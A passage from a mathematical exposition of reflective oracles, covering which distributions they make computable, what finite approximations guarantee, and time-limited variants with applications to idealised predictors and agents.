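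A distribution is O-sampled exactly when a machine with access to O can compute it to arbitrary precision, but a semimeasure can be O-sampled without being computable in this way. For example, the machine described earlier picks a number e with probability 2⁻ᵉ and outputs 1 if program e halts on input e. If O is limit-computable, no machine with access to O can compute the probability of outputting 1 to arbitrary precision, because it could then solve the halting problem.

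### How much depends on the choice of oracle

Every distribution is in C(O) for some O. To store a distribution μ, we can use the looping machine L that we used earlier to store a set of numbers, and let the oracle's answers about L on history x switch at μ's probability of a 1 after x. The completion of L is then μ. By using a different looping machine for each distribution, we can store any countable list of distributions in one oracle. But no oracle can store them all, because each C(O) is countable.

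At the other extreme, some distributions are in C(O) for every reflective oracle O. These include all computable distributions, and Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether there are any others. There seems to be no published answer, but a standard method from computability theory shows that there are no others.

Diamondstone and colleagues present the method for sets. Given an uncomputable set, every nonempty effectively closed class has a member that does not compute it. We need a version for distributions, which consist of real numbers. Let μ be an uncomputable distribution. Take the tree of chains of partial oracles whose infinite paths are names of step reflective oracles, and prune it once for each program. Suppose an infinite computable tree is left when we reach program i. We want to ensure that program i, reading an infinite path of the tree, fails to compute μ. There are three cases:

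1. For some string x and error bound δ, there is an infinite path on which program i never returns an estimate of μ(x). We keep only the nodes at which the program has not yet returned one.
2. For some x and δ, program i returns estimates on two infinite paths that are more than 2δ apart. At least one estimate is then off by more than δ. We keep only the paths that begin with the part of the chain the program read before returning that estimate.
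3. Program i always returns an estimate, and its estimates on different infinite paths are never more than 2δ apart. We leave the tree unchanged.

In the third case, program i is wrong on every path. If it were right on one path, an ordinary program could search for a level of the tree at which every node leads to an estimate of μ(x) and all the estimates are within 2δ of one another. Such a level exists because any node that leads to no infinite path eventually has no descendants left. The path on which program i is right passes through this level, so every estimate there would be within 3δ of μ(x), and μ would be computable.

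By compactness, some infinite path survives all the pruning. This path is a name of a step reflective oracle O, and no program can compute μ from it. Every member of C(O) is computable from this name, so μ is not in C(O). The distributions that belong to C(O) for every O are therefore exactly the computable ones.

The same is true if we allow only limit-computable oracles. If μ is not limit-computable, no such oracle makes it computable. If μ is limit-computable, a halting oracle can prune by searching for an infinite path on which program i returns either no estimate or a wrong one, and the surviving path is then limit-computable.

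We can also avoid countably many distributions at once by pruning for each pair of a program and a distribution. If we avoid the uncomputable members of C(O) this way, we get a second reflective oracle O′ such that C(O) and C(O′) have only the computable distributions in common. Two players with different reflective oracles may therefore share only the computable hypotheses.

### One predictor that contains the whole class

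With O fixed, a machine can compute the forecasts of a dominating predictor ξ and use them to build new hypotheses. Kusum proves that any distribution a program can compute from ξ's forecasts is also in C(O), so ξ dominates it too.

This lets ξ learn rules that cover only part of the data. Suppose every even bit repeats the bit before it, and the odd bits follow no computable pattern. Let ν be the distribution that follows the rule on even bits and uses ξ's own forecasts on odd bits. ν is in C(O), so ξ(x) ≥ c × ν(x) for some c > 0. On data that obey the rule, the forecasts for the odd bits cancel, which leaves

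the product of ξ's probabilities for the correct even bits ≥ c.

No factor is above 1, so the factors must converge to 1. ξ therefore learns the rule whatever the odd bits are. Kusum contrasts this with a 2011 result of Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that the ordinary Solomonoff semimeasure fails to learn the same rule on a sequence whose odd bits depend on the semimeasure's own forecasts. Kusum also extends the positive result to rules that give only computable lower and upper bounds on the probability of the next bit.

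The converse question is whether ξ's forecasts are enough to compute every member of C(O). Domination alone does not guarantee this. Kusum shows that for any distribution ρ that gives every string a positive probability, there is another distribution that is always within a factor of 2 of ρ but no program can compute from ρ's forecasts. The construction changes the forecasts only after the histories 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on. After the nth of these, it doubles or halves the odds of a 1, depending on the nth bit of a sequence that no program can compute from ρ's forecasts. A string can begin with at most one of these histories, so its probability changes by at most a factor of 2. But comparing the two sets of forecasts reveals every bit of the sequence, so no program can compute the new forecasts from ρ's.

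The new distribution may lie outside C(O), so this doesn't settle the question for ξ, which Kusum leaves open. However, the same histories can be used to store useful information. Kusum numbers all pairs of a machine and a history, and lets qₙ be the completed probability of a 1 for the nth pair. A new predictor ξ* then assigns probability 1/3 + qₙ/3 to a 1 after the nth special history and otherwise agrees with ξ.

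A machine with access to O can compute these forecasts, so ξ* is in C(O). Each changed forecast gives both bits a probability of at least 1/3, and at most one forecast changes along any sequence, so ξ*(x) ≥ ξ(x)/3 for every x. Therefore ξ* still dominates the whole class. A program can recover qₙ by reading the forecast after the nth special history, multiplying it by 3 and subtracting 1, so C(O) is exactly the set of distributions that programs can compute from the forecasts of ξ*. For each member of C(O), the shortest description in terms of these forecasts has the same length, up to a constant, as the shortest description of a machine that defines it.

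The forecasts of ξ* also determine the oracle, though Kusum does not mention this. For any query, some machine asks the oracle that query and outputs the reply. The probability that this machine outputs 1 is the oracle's answer probability, which is one of the numbers qₙ. Reading the forecasts of ξ* to any precision is therefore equivalent to value access to O, so ξ*, like O, has no simplest name.

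## What a finite approximation guarantees

Leike et al. and Wyeth et al. both state in their abstracts that a computer can approximate their constructions arbitrarily closely. This is true in that the search produces tables that converge to a reflective oracle. But a program that stops after finitely many steps has only one table. That table can approximate an oracle either by nearly satisfying the conditions for a reflective oracle or by having values near those of an oracle that satisfies them exactly.

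### Almost right and near a right answer

The same distinction exists for fixed points in general. A fixed point of a function F is a point x with F(x) = x. Yannakakis (2008), in *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes*, calls x a weak approximation if F moves it by at most ε, and a strong approximation if it is within ε of a fixed point. For the functions he considers, any point close enough to a fixed point is a weak approximation, but a weak approximation can be far from every fixed point.

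One of Yannakakis's examples is a game in which two players and chance move a token around a graph with n nodes. The first player's winning probabilities, one for each node, are a fixed point of a simple set of equations. If we start with all probabilities at 0 and apply the equations repeatedly, the values only rise. Their sum is at most n, so after at most n/ε rounds we reach a point where no value changes by more than ε. Yannakakis notes that this point is of no use for estimating the actual probabilities, because the values may still rise by many small steps.

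*Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* (2019) adds a third task, approximating one particular fixed point, such as the smallest. For reflective oracles, this would mean approximating an oracle chosen in advance. The search only has to find some reflective oracle, so only the first two tasks are relevant.

Anderson (1986), in *“Almost” implies “near”*, proves for a broad range of properties that an object that almost satisfies a property is near one that satisfies it exactly. This is compatible with the claims above because "almost" has no fixed size in the theorem. For a given problem and distance, a small enough ε guarantees an exact solution within that distance, but how small ε must be depends on the problem. *The Computational Complexity of Financial Networks with Credit Default Swaps* (2017) makes the same point about debts between banks. Each network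 has a suitable ε, but for any constant ε it is easy to construct networks in which approximate and exact solutions are far apart.

### A machine that asks twice

For each k, a program can find a partially reflective table in finite time by testing all k-partial oracles. Passing the test means only that no k-step run of the listed machines contradicts the table.

An example shows how much this determines. A machine T asks the oracle twice whether T outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. T outputs 1 if both replies are 0, and outputs 0 otherwise. All the machines in the examples below run on the empty input, so we omit it and write this query as (T, 1/2).

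If a reflective oracle returns 1 with probability a, then P₁ = (1 − a)². As with the liar machine, any value of P₁ other than 1/2 leads to a contradiction, so (1 − a)² = 1/2 and a = 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293. No table contains this number because it is irrational.

Suppose the query is among the first three in the list and T finishes within three steps. (A real machine would need more steps, but small numbers are easier to follow.) At k = 3, a table with the value v gives the reply 0 with probability v₀ = 1 − v − 1/8 and the reply 1 with probability v₁ = v − 1/8, with negative numbers replaced by 0. The run outputs 1 with probability v₀² and 0 with probability (v₀ + v₁)² − v₀². The test requires v = 1 if the probability of output 1 is above 1/2, and v = 0 if the probability of output 0 is above 1/2.

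| Value v | Probability of output 1 | Probability of output 0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49/64 | 0 | fails |
| 1/8 | 36/64 | 0 | fails |
| 2/8 | 25/64 | 11/64 | passes |
| 3/8 | 16/64 | 20/64 | passes |
| 4/8 | 9/64 | 27/64 | passes |
| 5/8 | 4/64 | 32/64 | passes |
| 6/8 | 1/64 | 35/64 | fails |
| 7/8 | 0 | 36/64 | fails |
| 1 | 0 | 49/64 | fails |

The values from 2/8 to 5/8 pass, and the largest is more than twice the true value. At k = 6, only 18/64, 19/64 and 20/64 pass, a range from 0.281 to 0.313. At k = 10, the range is 299/1024 to 301/1024.

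A table that passes at one level can't always be extended to the next. At k = 3, the values 4/8 and 5/8 both pass, although no reflective oracle is within reach of either. The values that pass at k = 4 are 4/16, 5/16 and 6/16, and neither 4/8 nor 5/8 can reach any of these because each can change by at most 1/16.

The range also depends on how we write the program. If T stops after a first reply of 1, its output is the same, but it makes fewer calls and so loses less probability. Only 2/8 and 3/8 then pass at k = 3. The smaller subtraction that Leike and colleagues use also narrows the range. With the original T, it allows 2/8 and 3/8 at k = 3 and only 19/64 at k = 6.

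Suppose a machine always finishes within k steps and makes at most B calls, all to listed queries. Each call ends the run with probability at most 2/2ᵏ, so the k-step run underestimates each output probability by at most 2B/2ᵏ. The table, used as an ordinary oracle without subtracting anything, therefore satisfies the two conditions for this machine up to an error of 2B/2ᵏ. For T, this error is 1/16 at k = 6 and about 0.004 at k = 10.

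A partially reflective table is almost right about machines that finish within k steps, but it can be completely wrong about machines that need more. For example, if an ordinary program outputs 1 at step k + 1, a table can pass at level k with the value 0 for that program, even though every reflective oracle gives the value 1.

### Almost right but far away

Even for machines that finish in time, an almost correct answer can be far from the correct one. Let R ask the oracle the query (R, 1/2) and then flip up to 20 coins. If all 20 are heads, R outputs the opposite of the reply. At the first tail, it flips one more coin and outputs the result, ignoring the reply. If the oracle replies 1 with probability a, then

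P₁ = 1/2 + (1/2 − a)/2²⁰.

A reflective oracle must have a = 1/2, for the same reason as with the liar machine. But P₁ differs from 1/2 by less than one part in two million, whatever a is. So an oracle that always replies 0 is almost right about R, even though its answer probability is off by 1/2.

The tables have the same problem. At k = 20, every value from 0 to 1 passes. If R finishes within 25 steps, only values from 15/32 to 17/32 pass at k = 25, and only those from 511/1024 to 513/1024 pass at k = 30. With 100 coins instead of 20, every value would still pass at k = 100. So no single k guarantees a fixed accuracy for all machines.

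### How far ahead a program would have to check

We can try to guarantee nearness by considering how a table can be extended. A table is extendible if it starts an infinite chain of partially reflective tables, each extending the last. Such a chain converges to a reflective oracle that is within 2⁻ᵏ of the chain's level-k table on the first k queries, so an extendible table is near a true oracle in the strong sense.

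If a table isn't extendible, there is a limit to how long a chain starting from it can be, because each table has only finitely many extensions. This is an instance of König's lemma, that every infinite, finitely branching tree has an infinite path (Cenzer and Remmel 2012, *Effectively Closed Sets*).

Level k has only finitely many tables, so all chains from the non-extendible ones end by some common level. Let K(k) be the lowest level such that every level-k table with a chain reaching that level is extendible. If we knew K(k), we could certify that a level-k table is extendible by finding a chain from it that reaches level K(k).

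But no computable function f satisfies f(k) ≥ K(k) for all k. If one did, a program could compute a reflective oracle. It would start with the first level-1 table that has a chain reaching level f(1), then take the first extension of that table that has a chain reaching level f(2), and so on. Every table it chose would be extendible, so it would never have to backtrack, and its kth table would be within 2⁻ᵏ of the limit.

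An upper bound on K would solve the halting problem, so it would be more powerful than a reflective oracle needs to be. There seems to be no published proof of this, but it follows from the finite games used earlier to find chains of any given length. For a program e, let Hₑ be the machine that runs e and outputs 1 if e halts, and let k be large enough that the first k queries include (Hₑ, 1/2).

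Suppose that Hₑ outputs 1 after exactly t steps, where t is greater than k. If we stop all machines after t − 1 steps and let the unfinished ones output 0, the correct answer to the query (Hₑ, 1/2) is 0. The finite game then gives a chain up to level t − 1 in which this query always has the value 0. The chain's level-k table therefore has a chain reaching level t − 1, but it isn't extendible, because the test at level t requires the query to have the value 1 and no later table can give it that value. So K(k) is at least t. This also holds if t is at most k, because K(k) can't be less than k.

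So if f(k) ≥ K(k), we can decide whether e halts by running Hₑ for f(k) steps. If Hₑ hasn't output 1 by then, it never will. Conversely, a program with a halting oracle can compute K, because an ordinary program can detect when all the chains from a table have ended.

Bounding how far ahead we need to check is therefore harder than finding a reflective oracle. Consistent guesses are enough to choose an extendible table at every level, and some sets of consistent guesses can't be used to solve the halting problem. Those guesses don't determine which of the rejected tables were also extendible.

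### Answers that a program can certify

A program can rule out tables that aren't extendible, since their chains eventually end. A comment on Taylor's post on consistent guessing describes this as a general feature of such problems, where a program can list the constraints but can't necessarily compute an object that satisfies them all.

Elimination can certify a table only if it is the last one left at its level. Once the list includes a query about a machine that loops forever, at least two tables always remain, because reflective oracles may answer that query with 0 or 1, and both answers lead to extendible tables.

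A program can still certify the answers to some individual queries. Suppose every reflective oracle answers a given query with the same probability a, as they all do for T and R. For a fixed level k, the program looks further and further ahead and discards the level-k tables whose chains have ended. The extendible tables all have values within 2⁻ᵏ of a for this query, and the program eventually discards all the others. The remaining values then lie in an interval of length 2 × 2⁻ᵏ, and the program can stop.

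The program can then return any of these values. It never discards the table we get by rounding a reflective oracle, so a is within half a grid step of one of the remaining values. The returned value is therefore within 2.5 × 2⁻ᵏ of a. The program doesn't need K(k) for this, because it can check whether the remaining values are close enough together.

A single program can therefore compute, to any chosen precision, the answer to every query on which all reflective oracles agree. This is a standard consequence of compactness, though no published source seems to apply it to reflective oracles. If the oracles disagree on a query by more than the chosen precision, the program runs forever.

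The uncomputability of reflective oracles therefore comes from queries that they can answer in more than one way. For an ordinary program M, all reflective oracles give the same answer to (M, 1/2) exactly when M outputs a bit. We can find that bit by running M, but an oracle must also answer for programs that never output a bit, and no program can reliably identify those.

### How often the search changes its mind

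The search for a limit-computable oracle returns no certificate with its current table, but we can bound how many times it will revise that table. If the search skips tables it has already exhausted, it visits each table at most once, so at level k it visits at most (2ᵏ + 1)ᵏ tables, the number of possible tables at that level.

| Level k | Possible tables |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 25 |
| 3 | 729 |
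| 4 | 83,521 |
| 5 | 39,135,393 |
| 10 | about 10³⁰ |

Cole and Simpson (2008), in *Mass Problems and Hyperarithmeticity*, call a function "boundedly limit recursive" if, for each input, a program can produce successive guesses that settle on the correct value, and a computable function of the input bounds how many times the guess changes. Limit-computability is weaker because it requires only that the number of changes be finite. They note that a function is boundedly limit recursive exactly when it is computable with a halting oracle and a program can calculate in advance how much of the oracle the computation will use. The function that takes k to the search's final level-k table is boundedly limit recursive.

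The bound lets us find that table with a halting oracle. We first determine how many tables the search visits at level k. For any number i, we can ask the oracle whether the search visits more than i tables at that level, because a program can run the search and halt when it reaches table i + 1. There are (2ᵏ + 1)ᵏ possible totals, so a binary search finds the right one with at most k² + 1 questions. We then run the search until it has visited that many tables at level k, and the last of them is final. At level 10, this takes at most 101 questions, even though there are about 10³⁰ possible tables.

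Without the halting oracle, the bound is much less useful. After the search has visited a million tables at some level, the next revision may come one step later, after more steps than any feasible computation could run, or never. No computable function bounds the time of the last revision, because such a bound would solve the halting problem, by the same argument as for the final chain.

The long waits come from wrong tables that pass many tests. Before settling at level k, the search is always exploring chains from some non-extendible table at level k or below. These chains all end by level max(K(1), …, K(k)), so the search can't go beyond that level until it has settled on its first k tables. The total number of steps is finite only because K(k) is finite, and K has no computable upper bound.

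### Allowing a fixed error

Since exact answers can be irrational, it might seem that the problem becomes easier if we allow a small error in the conditions themselves. Let ε be a positive number (and no longer the empty string). An oracle is ε-reflective if, for every machine T and threshold p,

1. if P₁(T) > p + ε, then O(T, p) = 1;
2. if P₀(T) > 1 − p + ε, then O(T, p) = 0;

and similarly for all other inputs. For a machine that always outputs a bit, the oracle has to be right only when the true probability differs from p by more than ε.

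This removes the need for irrational answers in the examples. With ε = 0.01, any answer probability from about 0.286 to 0.3 works for the machine T that asks twice. For example, a = 0.3 gives P₁ = 0.49, which is within ε of 1/2. But the oracle still has to randomise. For the liar machine, the answer probability must be between 1/2 − ε and 1/2 + ε, so a fixed reply of 0 or 1 is impossible when ε is below 1/2.

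But for every ε below 1/2, an ε-reflective oracle for all machines is uncomputable, because it still solves consistent guessing. If an ordinary program M outputs a bit, it does so with probability 1, which exceeds 1/2 + ε, so the oracle must answer the query (M, 1/2) with that bit. Rounding the oracle's answer probabilities therefore gives consistent guesses, as with an exact reflective oracle.

The limit of 1/2 is sharp. With ε = 1/2, an oracle can answer 1 whenever p is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise, without examining the machine. It never violates the conditions, because an answer would be wrong only if the machine output some bit with probability above 1.

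Allowing a larger error ε doesn't make an ε-reflective oracle easier to compute, as long as ε stays below 1/2. Consistent guesses are enough to compute an exact reflective oracle, so anything that computes an ε-reflective oracle can also compute an exact one. The two oracles need not be close to each other. For example, an ε-reflective oracle can answer 0 for R, while the exact one must answer 1/2.

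A machine that receives only the oracle's random replies can also reduce the error, although this seems to be unpublished. Suppose O is 0.4-reflective and we want an error of 0.01. To ask whether T outputs 1 with probability above p, we write a new machine that runs 12,000 copies of T in parallel. It outputs 1 once more than a fraction p of all the copies have output 1, and outputs 0 once more than a fraction 1 − p have output 0. We then ask O whether the new machine outputs 1 with probability above 1/2.

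Suppose T outputs 1 with probability above p + 0.01. Then Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, implies that the new machine outputs 1 with probability above 0.9. This exceeds 1/2 by more than 0.4, so O must answer 1. Similarly, O must answer 0 if T outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p + 0.01.

The copies of T may query the oracle too, so we also have to replace each of their queries with one about the corresponding new machine. T then behaves exactly as if it were using the improved oracle, which answers each query with O's answer to the rewritten one. The improved oracle is therefore 0.01-reflective. For any starting ε below 1/2, we can reduce the error to any positive value by running enough copies.

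The uncomputability proof depends only on the absence of a time limit. The program M in the proof makes no oracle calls and flips no coins, and whenever it outputs a bit, its output probability is as far from the threshold as possible, so the proof doesn't need self-reference between machines, irrational probabilities or exact comparisons. If M had to finish within a known number of steps, a program could run it for that long and read off the answer.

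## Reflective oracles for machines with a time limit

A program can calculate the output probabilities of any machine that makes no oracle calls and must finish within a known number of steps. Time-limited machines that call the oracle are harder, because their output probabilities depend on the oracle's answers about other machines. But if a finite set of these machines query the oracle only about one another, a program can find exact answers for all of them.

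### A finite set of machines

Suppose there are n queries (T₁, p₁), …, (Tₙ, pₙ), where each machine Tᵢ runs on the empty input. Each machine outputs a bit and halts within a fixed number of steps, whatever the oracle returns, and makes only queries on the list. Let xᵢ be the probability that the oracle returns 1 on query i.

The probability that Tᵢ outputs 1 is then a polynomial fᵢ(x) in x₁, …, xₙ with rational coefficients. It is the sum, over all runs that output 1, of a product with a factor of 1/2 for each coin flip, xⱼ for each reply of 1 to query j, and 1 − xⱼ for each reply of 0. Fallenstein and colleagues use the same polynomials, but require only that the machines halt with probability 1 and make a bounded number of calls. Without a time limit, a machine may flip arbitrarily many coins, so a program may only be able to approximate the coefficients.

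The oracle is reflective on these queries if, for each i, one of the following holds:

- xᵢ = 0 and fᵢ(x) ≤ pᵢ;
- xᵢ = 1 and fᵢ(x) ≥ pᵢ;
- 0 < xᵢ < 1 and fᵢ(x) = pᵢ.

For example, suppose machine A queries the oracle twice on (B, 1/2) and outputs 1 if both answers are 1, and 0 otherwise. Machine B queries the oracle once on (A, 1/2) and outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 to (A, 1/2) with probability x and to (B, 1/2) with probability y, then A outputs 1 with probability y² and B outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

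If x = 0, B always outputs 1, so y = 1. Then A always outputs 1, so x must be 1, which is a contradiction. If x = 1, B always outputs 0, so y = 0. Then A always outputs 0, so x must be 0, which is also a contradiction. So x lies strictly between 0 and 1, which requires y² = 1/2 and therefore y = 1/√2, or about 0.707. Since y also lies strictly between 0 and 1, we need 1 − x = 1/2, so x = 1/2.

If B instead outputs the reply unchanged, there are three solutions: x = y = 0, x = y = 1, and again x = 1/2 with y = 1/√2.

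Every such system has a solution, by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Define a map that replaces each xᵢ with xᵢ + fᵢ(x) − pᵢ, or with 0 if that is negative and 1 if it is greater than 1. This map is continuous and takes lists of n numbers between 0 and 1 to lists of the same kind, so it leaves some list unchanged. If fᵢ(x) > pᵢ, the map increases xᵢ unless xᵢ is already 1, and if fᵢ(x) < pᵢ, it decreases xᵢ unless xᵢ is already 0. So the unchanged lists are exactly the solutions. The argument is routine, but no published source seems to apply it to reflective oracles.

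A program can find a solution with Alfred Tarski's decision procedure for real algebra. The procedure decides any statement about real numbers that combines polynomial equations and inequalities with rational coefficients using "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there is". We can use it to check whether there is a solution with x₁ ≤ 1/2, then, depending on the answer, one with x₁ ≤ 1/4 or x₁ ≤ 3/4, and so on. This leads to the smallest possible x₁, and we can then look for the smallest x₂ compatible with it. These numbers are all roots of polynomials with rational coefficients, so a program can write each one exactly by giving the polynomial and an interval that contains only one of its roots.

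The procedure also determines whether all solutions agree on a query. No program can do this for machines without a time limit, because all reflective oracles agree about an ordinary program only if it outputs a bit.

The game that Fallenstein and colleagues use gives a second method. For A and B, the game has 10 players: two who represent x and y, four who copy them, and an opponent for each copying player. A copying player earns 1 if it makes the same choice as its opponent. The opponent earns 1 if it makes the same choice as the original player and the copying player does not.

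Suppose the original player chooses 1 with probability x and the copying player does so with probability c. The opponent earns c(1 − x) on average by choosing 0, and (1 − c)x by choosing 1. If c > x, then 0 is better for the opponent, so the copying player should always choose 0. But then c = 0, which contradicts c > x. If c < x, the same argument gives c = 1, again a contradiction. So c = x in every Nash equilibrium.

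### Why limiting each query is not enough

We might put a time limit on each query to get an oracle for all fast machines rather than a chosen list. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* (2018), a forum post by Diffractor, explains why the obvious version fails. In that version, a query includes a number n, and the oracle has to be right about every machine that finishes in a number of steps polynomial in n.

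Let M be any ordinary program that may output a bit, and let E be a machine that does the following on input n:

1. Run M for n steps. If M outputs a bit, output the same bit.
2. Otherwise, ask the oracle whether E outputs 1 on input 2ⁿ with probability above 1/2, and output the reply.

In binary, 2ⁿ is a 1 followed by n zeros, so E can write it in about n steps. E therefore runs in polynomial time on every input, and the oracle has to be right about it. But each query gives the next copy of E an exponentially larger budget. If n starts at 1, the next budgets are 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶.

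If M outputs a bit, some copy in this chain has enough time to compute it. The oracle must report that bit to the previous copy, which outputs it, and so on back to the first copy. So a single query about E on input 1 returns M's bit if M outputs one. An oracle of this kind solves consistent guessing, so no program can compute the oracle.

The exponential growth isn't essential. If E's query used n + 1 instead of 2ⁿ, the chain would be longer but would still reach any number of steps.

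### Budgets that cannot grow

Diffractor repairs this by not allowing budgets to increase from one query to the next. For a fixed budget C, a C-reflective oracle must be right about any machine that halts within C steps and has access to a C-reflective oracle. *Bounded Oracle Induction*, a later post that uses these oracles, gives a clearer condition: the machine must obey the time limit and may query the oracle only about machines that obey the same limit. The oracle can answer any other query arbitrarily.

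The condition is circular, but a program can apply it by elimination. A machine can't write a query longer than C symbols in C steps, so only finitely many queries matter. The program starts with all machines that appear in these queries. It first removes any machine that runs for more than C steps on some sequence of coin flips and replies. It then repeatedly removes any machine that can query a removed one, until no such machines remain.

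Diffractor argues that an equilibrium exists because the number of queries is finite. A reader commented that this didn't seem rigorous, but expected that a rigorous proof was possible. The previous argument provides one. The remaining machines halt within C steps and query only one another, so the argument shows that exact answers exist for all of them. (Machines that output something other than 0 or 1 can count as outputting 0.) A program given C can find these answers using real algebra, and so can compute a C-reflective oracle.

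If budgets had to *decrease* with each query, we wouldn't need a fixed-point theorem. Machines with the smallest budget couldn't make any queries, so we could calculate their output probabilities directly, then those of machines with the next smallest budget, and so on. But a machine couldn't query the oracle about itself, and two players couldn't query it about each other. Allowing equal budgets makes both kinds of query possible without letting the machines gain time.

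The oracle's answers still take longer to compute than the time limit allows. If a program could estimate every answer probability to within 1/3 fast enough, a machine could run it within C steps and contradict the prediction about itself, as before.

### What time-limited oracles can compute

Diffractor states two theorems about the power of these oracles, where n is the length of the input and the budget depends on n.

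1. There is a constant c such that, for any function f, a machine with a c·f(n)-reflective oracle can solve in time c·f(n) every problem that an ordinary machine can solve with f(n) cells of memory.
2. There is a constant c such that, for any function f that a program can compute in time proportional to f(n), a machine with a c·f(n)-reflective oracle can solve in time c·f(n) every problem that a nondeterministic machine can solve in time f(n).

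A nondeterministic machine may make arbitrary choices as it runs, and accepts an input if at least one sequence of choices leads to acceptance. (In both theorems, c seems to have to depend on the original machine, because a machine with more symbols needs longer queries to describe its memory.)

The proof of the first theorem splits a long computation into a chain of short ones. A machine runs the original computation for a constant number of steps, writes down the contents of its memory, and asks the oracle what a similar machine would output if it started with those contents. Diffractor compares this to people who each do a little work on a sheet of paper and pass it on. The computation may take exponentially many steps, but its memory always fits into a query.

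The reader who questioned the existence proof also found this proof unclear. It is easier to follow from the end of the chain. The last machine finishes the computation and outputs the answer with certainty, so the oracle has to report that answer to the second-to-last machine, which also outputs it with certainty. The same step repeats until the answer reaches the first machine. Because every output in the chain is certain, errors don't accumulate however long the chain is, and an ε-reflective oracle with ε below 1/2 would also work.

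The proof of the second theorem uses only one query. We replace the nondeterministic machine with one that makes its choices by flipping L coins. If some sequence of choices leads to acceptance, the new machine accepts with probability at least 2⁻ᴸ, and otherwise it never accepts. We ask the oracle whether the new machine accepts with probability above 2⁻⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾.

*Bounded Oracle Induction* uses the same method to determine whether a logical formula with yes-or-no variables has a solution. A formula with 20 variables has 1,048,576 possible assignments. If exactly one is a solution, a random assignment satisfies the formula with probability 2⁻²⁰, and one query with threshold 2⁻²¹ distinguishes this from a formula with no solution. We could also count the solutions exactly by binary search in at most 21 queries.

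This proof requires the oracle to be right about tiny differences in probability, which an ε-reflective oracle need not be. The result holds without this requirement, because an ordinary machine can try all sequences of f(n) choices one after another, reusing the same memory. The second theorem therefore follows from the first, with a larger constant.

Standard methods give an upper bound on what these oracles can compute, and a stronger lower bound than the two theorems do, although neither bound seems to have been published. Suppose the budget is polynomial in n.

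For the lower bound, consider an ordinary computation that takes exponentially many steps. Its memory may be too large to write in a query, so we ask about one cell at a time. The content of a cell at step s depends only on the contents of a few neighbouring cells at step s − 1, so a machine can work it out by querying the oracle about those cells. Step numbers and cell positions have only polynomially many digits, so every machine stays within its budget, and every answer is certain for the same reason as in the chain. A polynomial budget is therefore enough to solve every problem that an ordinary machine can solve in exponential time. Some of these problems have no polynomial-time solution, so no program can compute the oracle's answers in time polynomial in the budget.

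For the upper bound, a C-reflective oracle involves at most about 2ᶜ queries, and each machine has at most 2ᶜ runs. The system of equations and inequalities therefore has size exponential in C. Known algorithms can decide whether such a system has a real solution using memory polynomial in its size. So an ordinary machine with exponential memory can solve any problem that a machine with a polynomial budget can solve reliably with every such oracle.

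Aaronson, in *Stuff That's Happened*, describes a similar contrast between bounded and unbounded problems in work on closed timelike curves, hypothetical paths that lead back to their own past. A computer that sends data along such a curve must receive the same data it sent, so the data must be a fixed point of its computation. Finding this fixed point is as hard as the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory if the size of the data is bounded, and as hard as the halting problem if it is not. This is only an analogy, because the maps for closed timelike curves are linear, whereas machines that make several oracle calls lead to polynomials of higher degree. Finding an unbounded reflective oracle is also easier than solving the halting problem.

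### Predictors and agents with a time limit

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, uses Solomonoff induction to predict the results of its actions. According to MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* (2015), AIXI can't accurately model a game against another instance of itself, because it is more powerful than the environments it can model. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) removes this restriction with a reflective oracle, but the paper's predictor and agent have no time limit.

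Hutter had already described AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI that considers only programs of length at most l and running time at most t. Its own computation time is on the order of t × 2ˡ. Early forum discussions of reflective oracles mention a computable agent of the same kind. Diffractor expects that time-limited oracles can be used to build one, but does not construct it.

The 2015 predictor would need changes to run within a time limit. To predict the next bit, it picks a random hypothesis, accepts it with the probability that the hypothesis gives to the data so far, and otherwise starts again. If the data are n bits that look like coin flips, this takes roughly 2ⁿ attempts on average. To sample from a machine's completion, the predictor also uses a binary search that stops with probability 1/2 after each query, so it takes two queries on average but has no fixed maximum. This second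 problem is easy to fix, because cutting the search off after d queries changes the output probability by at most 2⁻ᵈ.

*Bounded Oracle Induction* avoids the repeated attempts by finding two probabilities with binary search and dividing one by the other. The post develops a version of logical induction, which assigns probabilities to unproved statements by treating the probabilities as market prices. The prices must prevent any trader with limited computing time from making unlimited profits at limited risk.

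On day t, the predictor outputs a random string of l(t) bits. With probability 2⁻⁽ᵗ⁺³⁾, it chooses the bits by flipping coins. Otherwise it picks a random program as a trader and gives it a time limit f(t) and a loss budget. The trader returns a condition on the string, such as "bits 3 and 7 are equal". The predictor then outputs a string drawn approximately from *its own distribution*, restricted to strings that satisfy the condition. If the trader breaks a rule or might exceed its budget, the predictor ignores the condition.

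The distribution on day t is therefore defined in terms of itself. The predictor can't compute it by running itself, because that would never end, so it queries the oracle about its own output. The occasional coin flips give every string a probability of at least 2⁻⁽ˡ⁽ᵗ⁾⁺ᵗ⁺³⁾, so a binary search with slightly more than l(t) + 2t queries can estimate even the smallest probabilities with a small relative error.

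A trader spends one dollar a day. Suppose the predictor gives a condition probability 1/4. A trader who bets the dollar on that condition gets back four dollars if it turns out true and nothing otherwise. This is the same as buying four shares at 25 cents each, as in ordinary logical induction. The post states that no trader with a running time below f(t) can exploit the predictor, and leaves the proof to a sequel. Whether the predictor has all the useful properties of logical inductors depends on a conjecture about which trading strategies can be carried over.

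The predictor takes longer to run than the traders. The oracle has to cover running times of order

l(t)³ + t³l(t)² + l(t)f(t) + f(t) log f(t),

which is more than f(t). So the predictor isn't one of the programs that it is guaranteed to withstand. But the traders can still query the oracle about its forecasts, because writing a query takes much less time than running the predictor.

### The cost of finding the answers

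Standard algorithms from real algebra can solve any finite system exactly, but they take time exponential in the number of queries. Research on Nash equilibria suggests that no method is fast in general, and that the difficulty depends on the kind of approximation we want.

The connection runs through a construction by Fallenstein and colleagues, which turns any game with rational payoffs into a set of queries. Suppose each player chooses 0 or 1 and receives a payoff between 0 and 1. For each player i, a machine Eᵢ gets the other players' choices by querying the oracle about their machines. It then calculates the payoffs u(0) and u(1) that player i would receive for each choice, and outputs 1 with probability

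(u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2.

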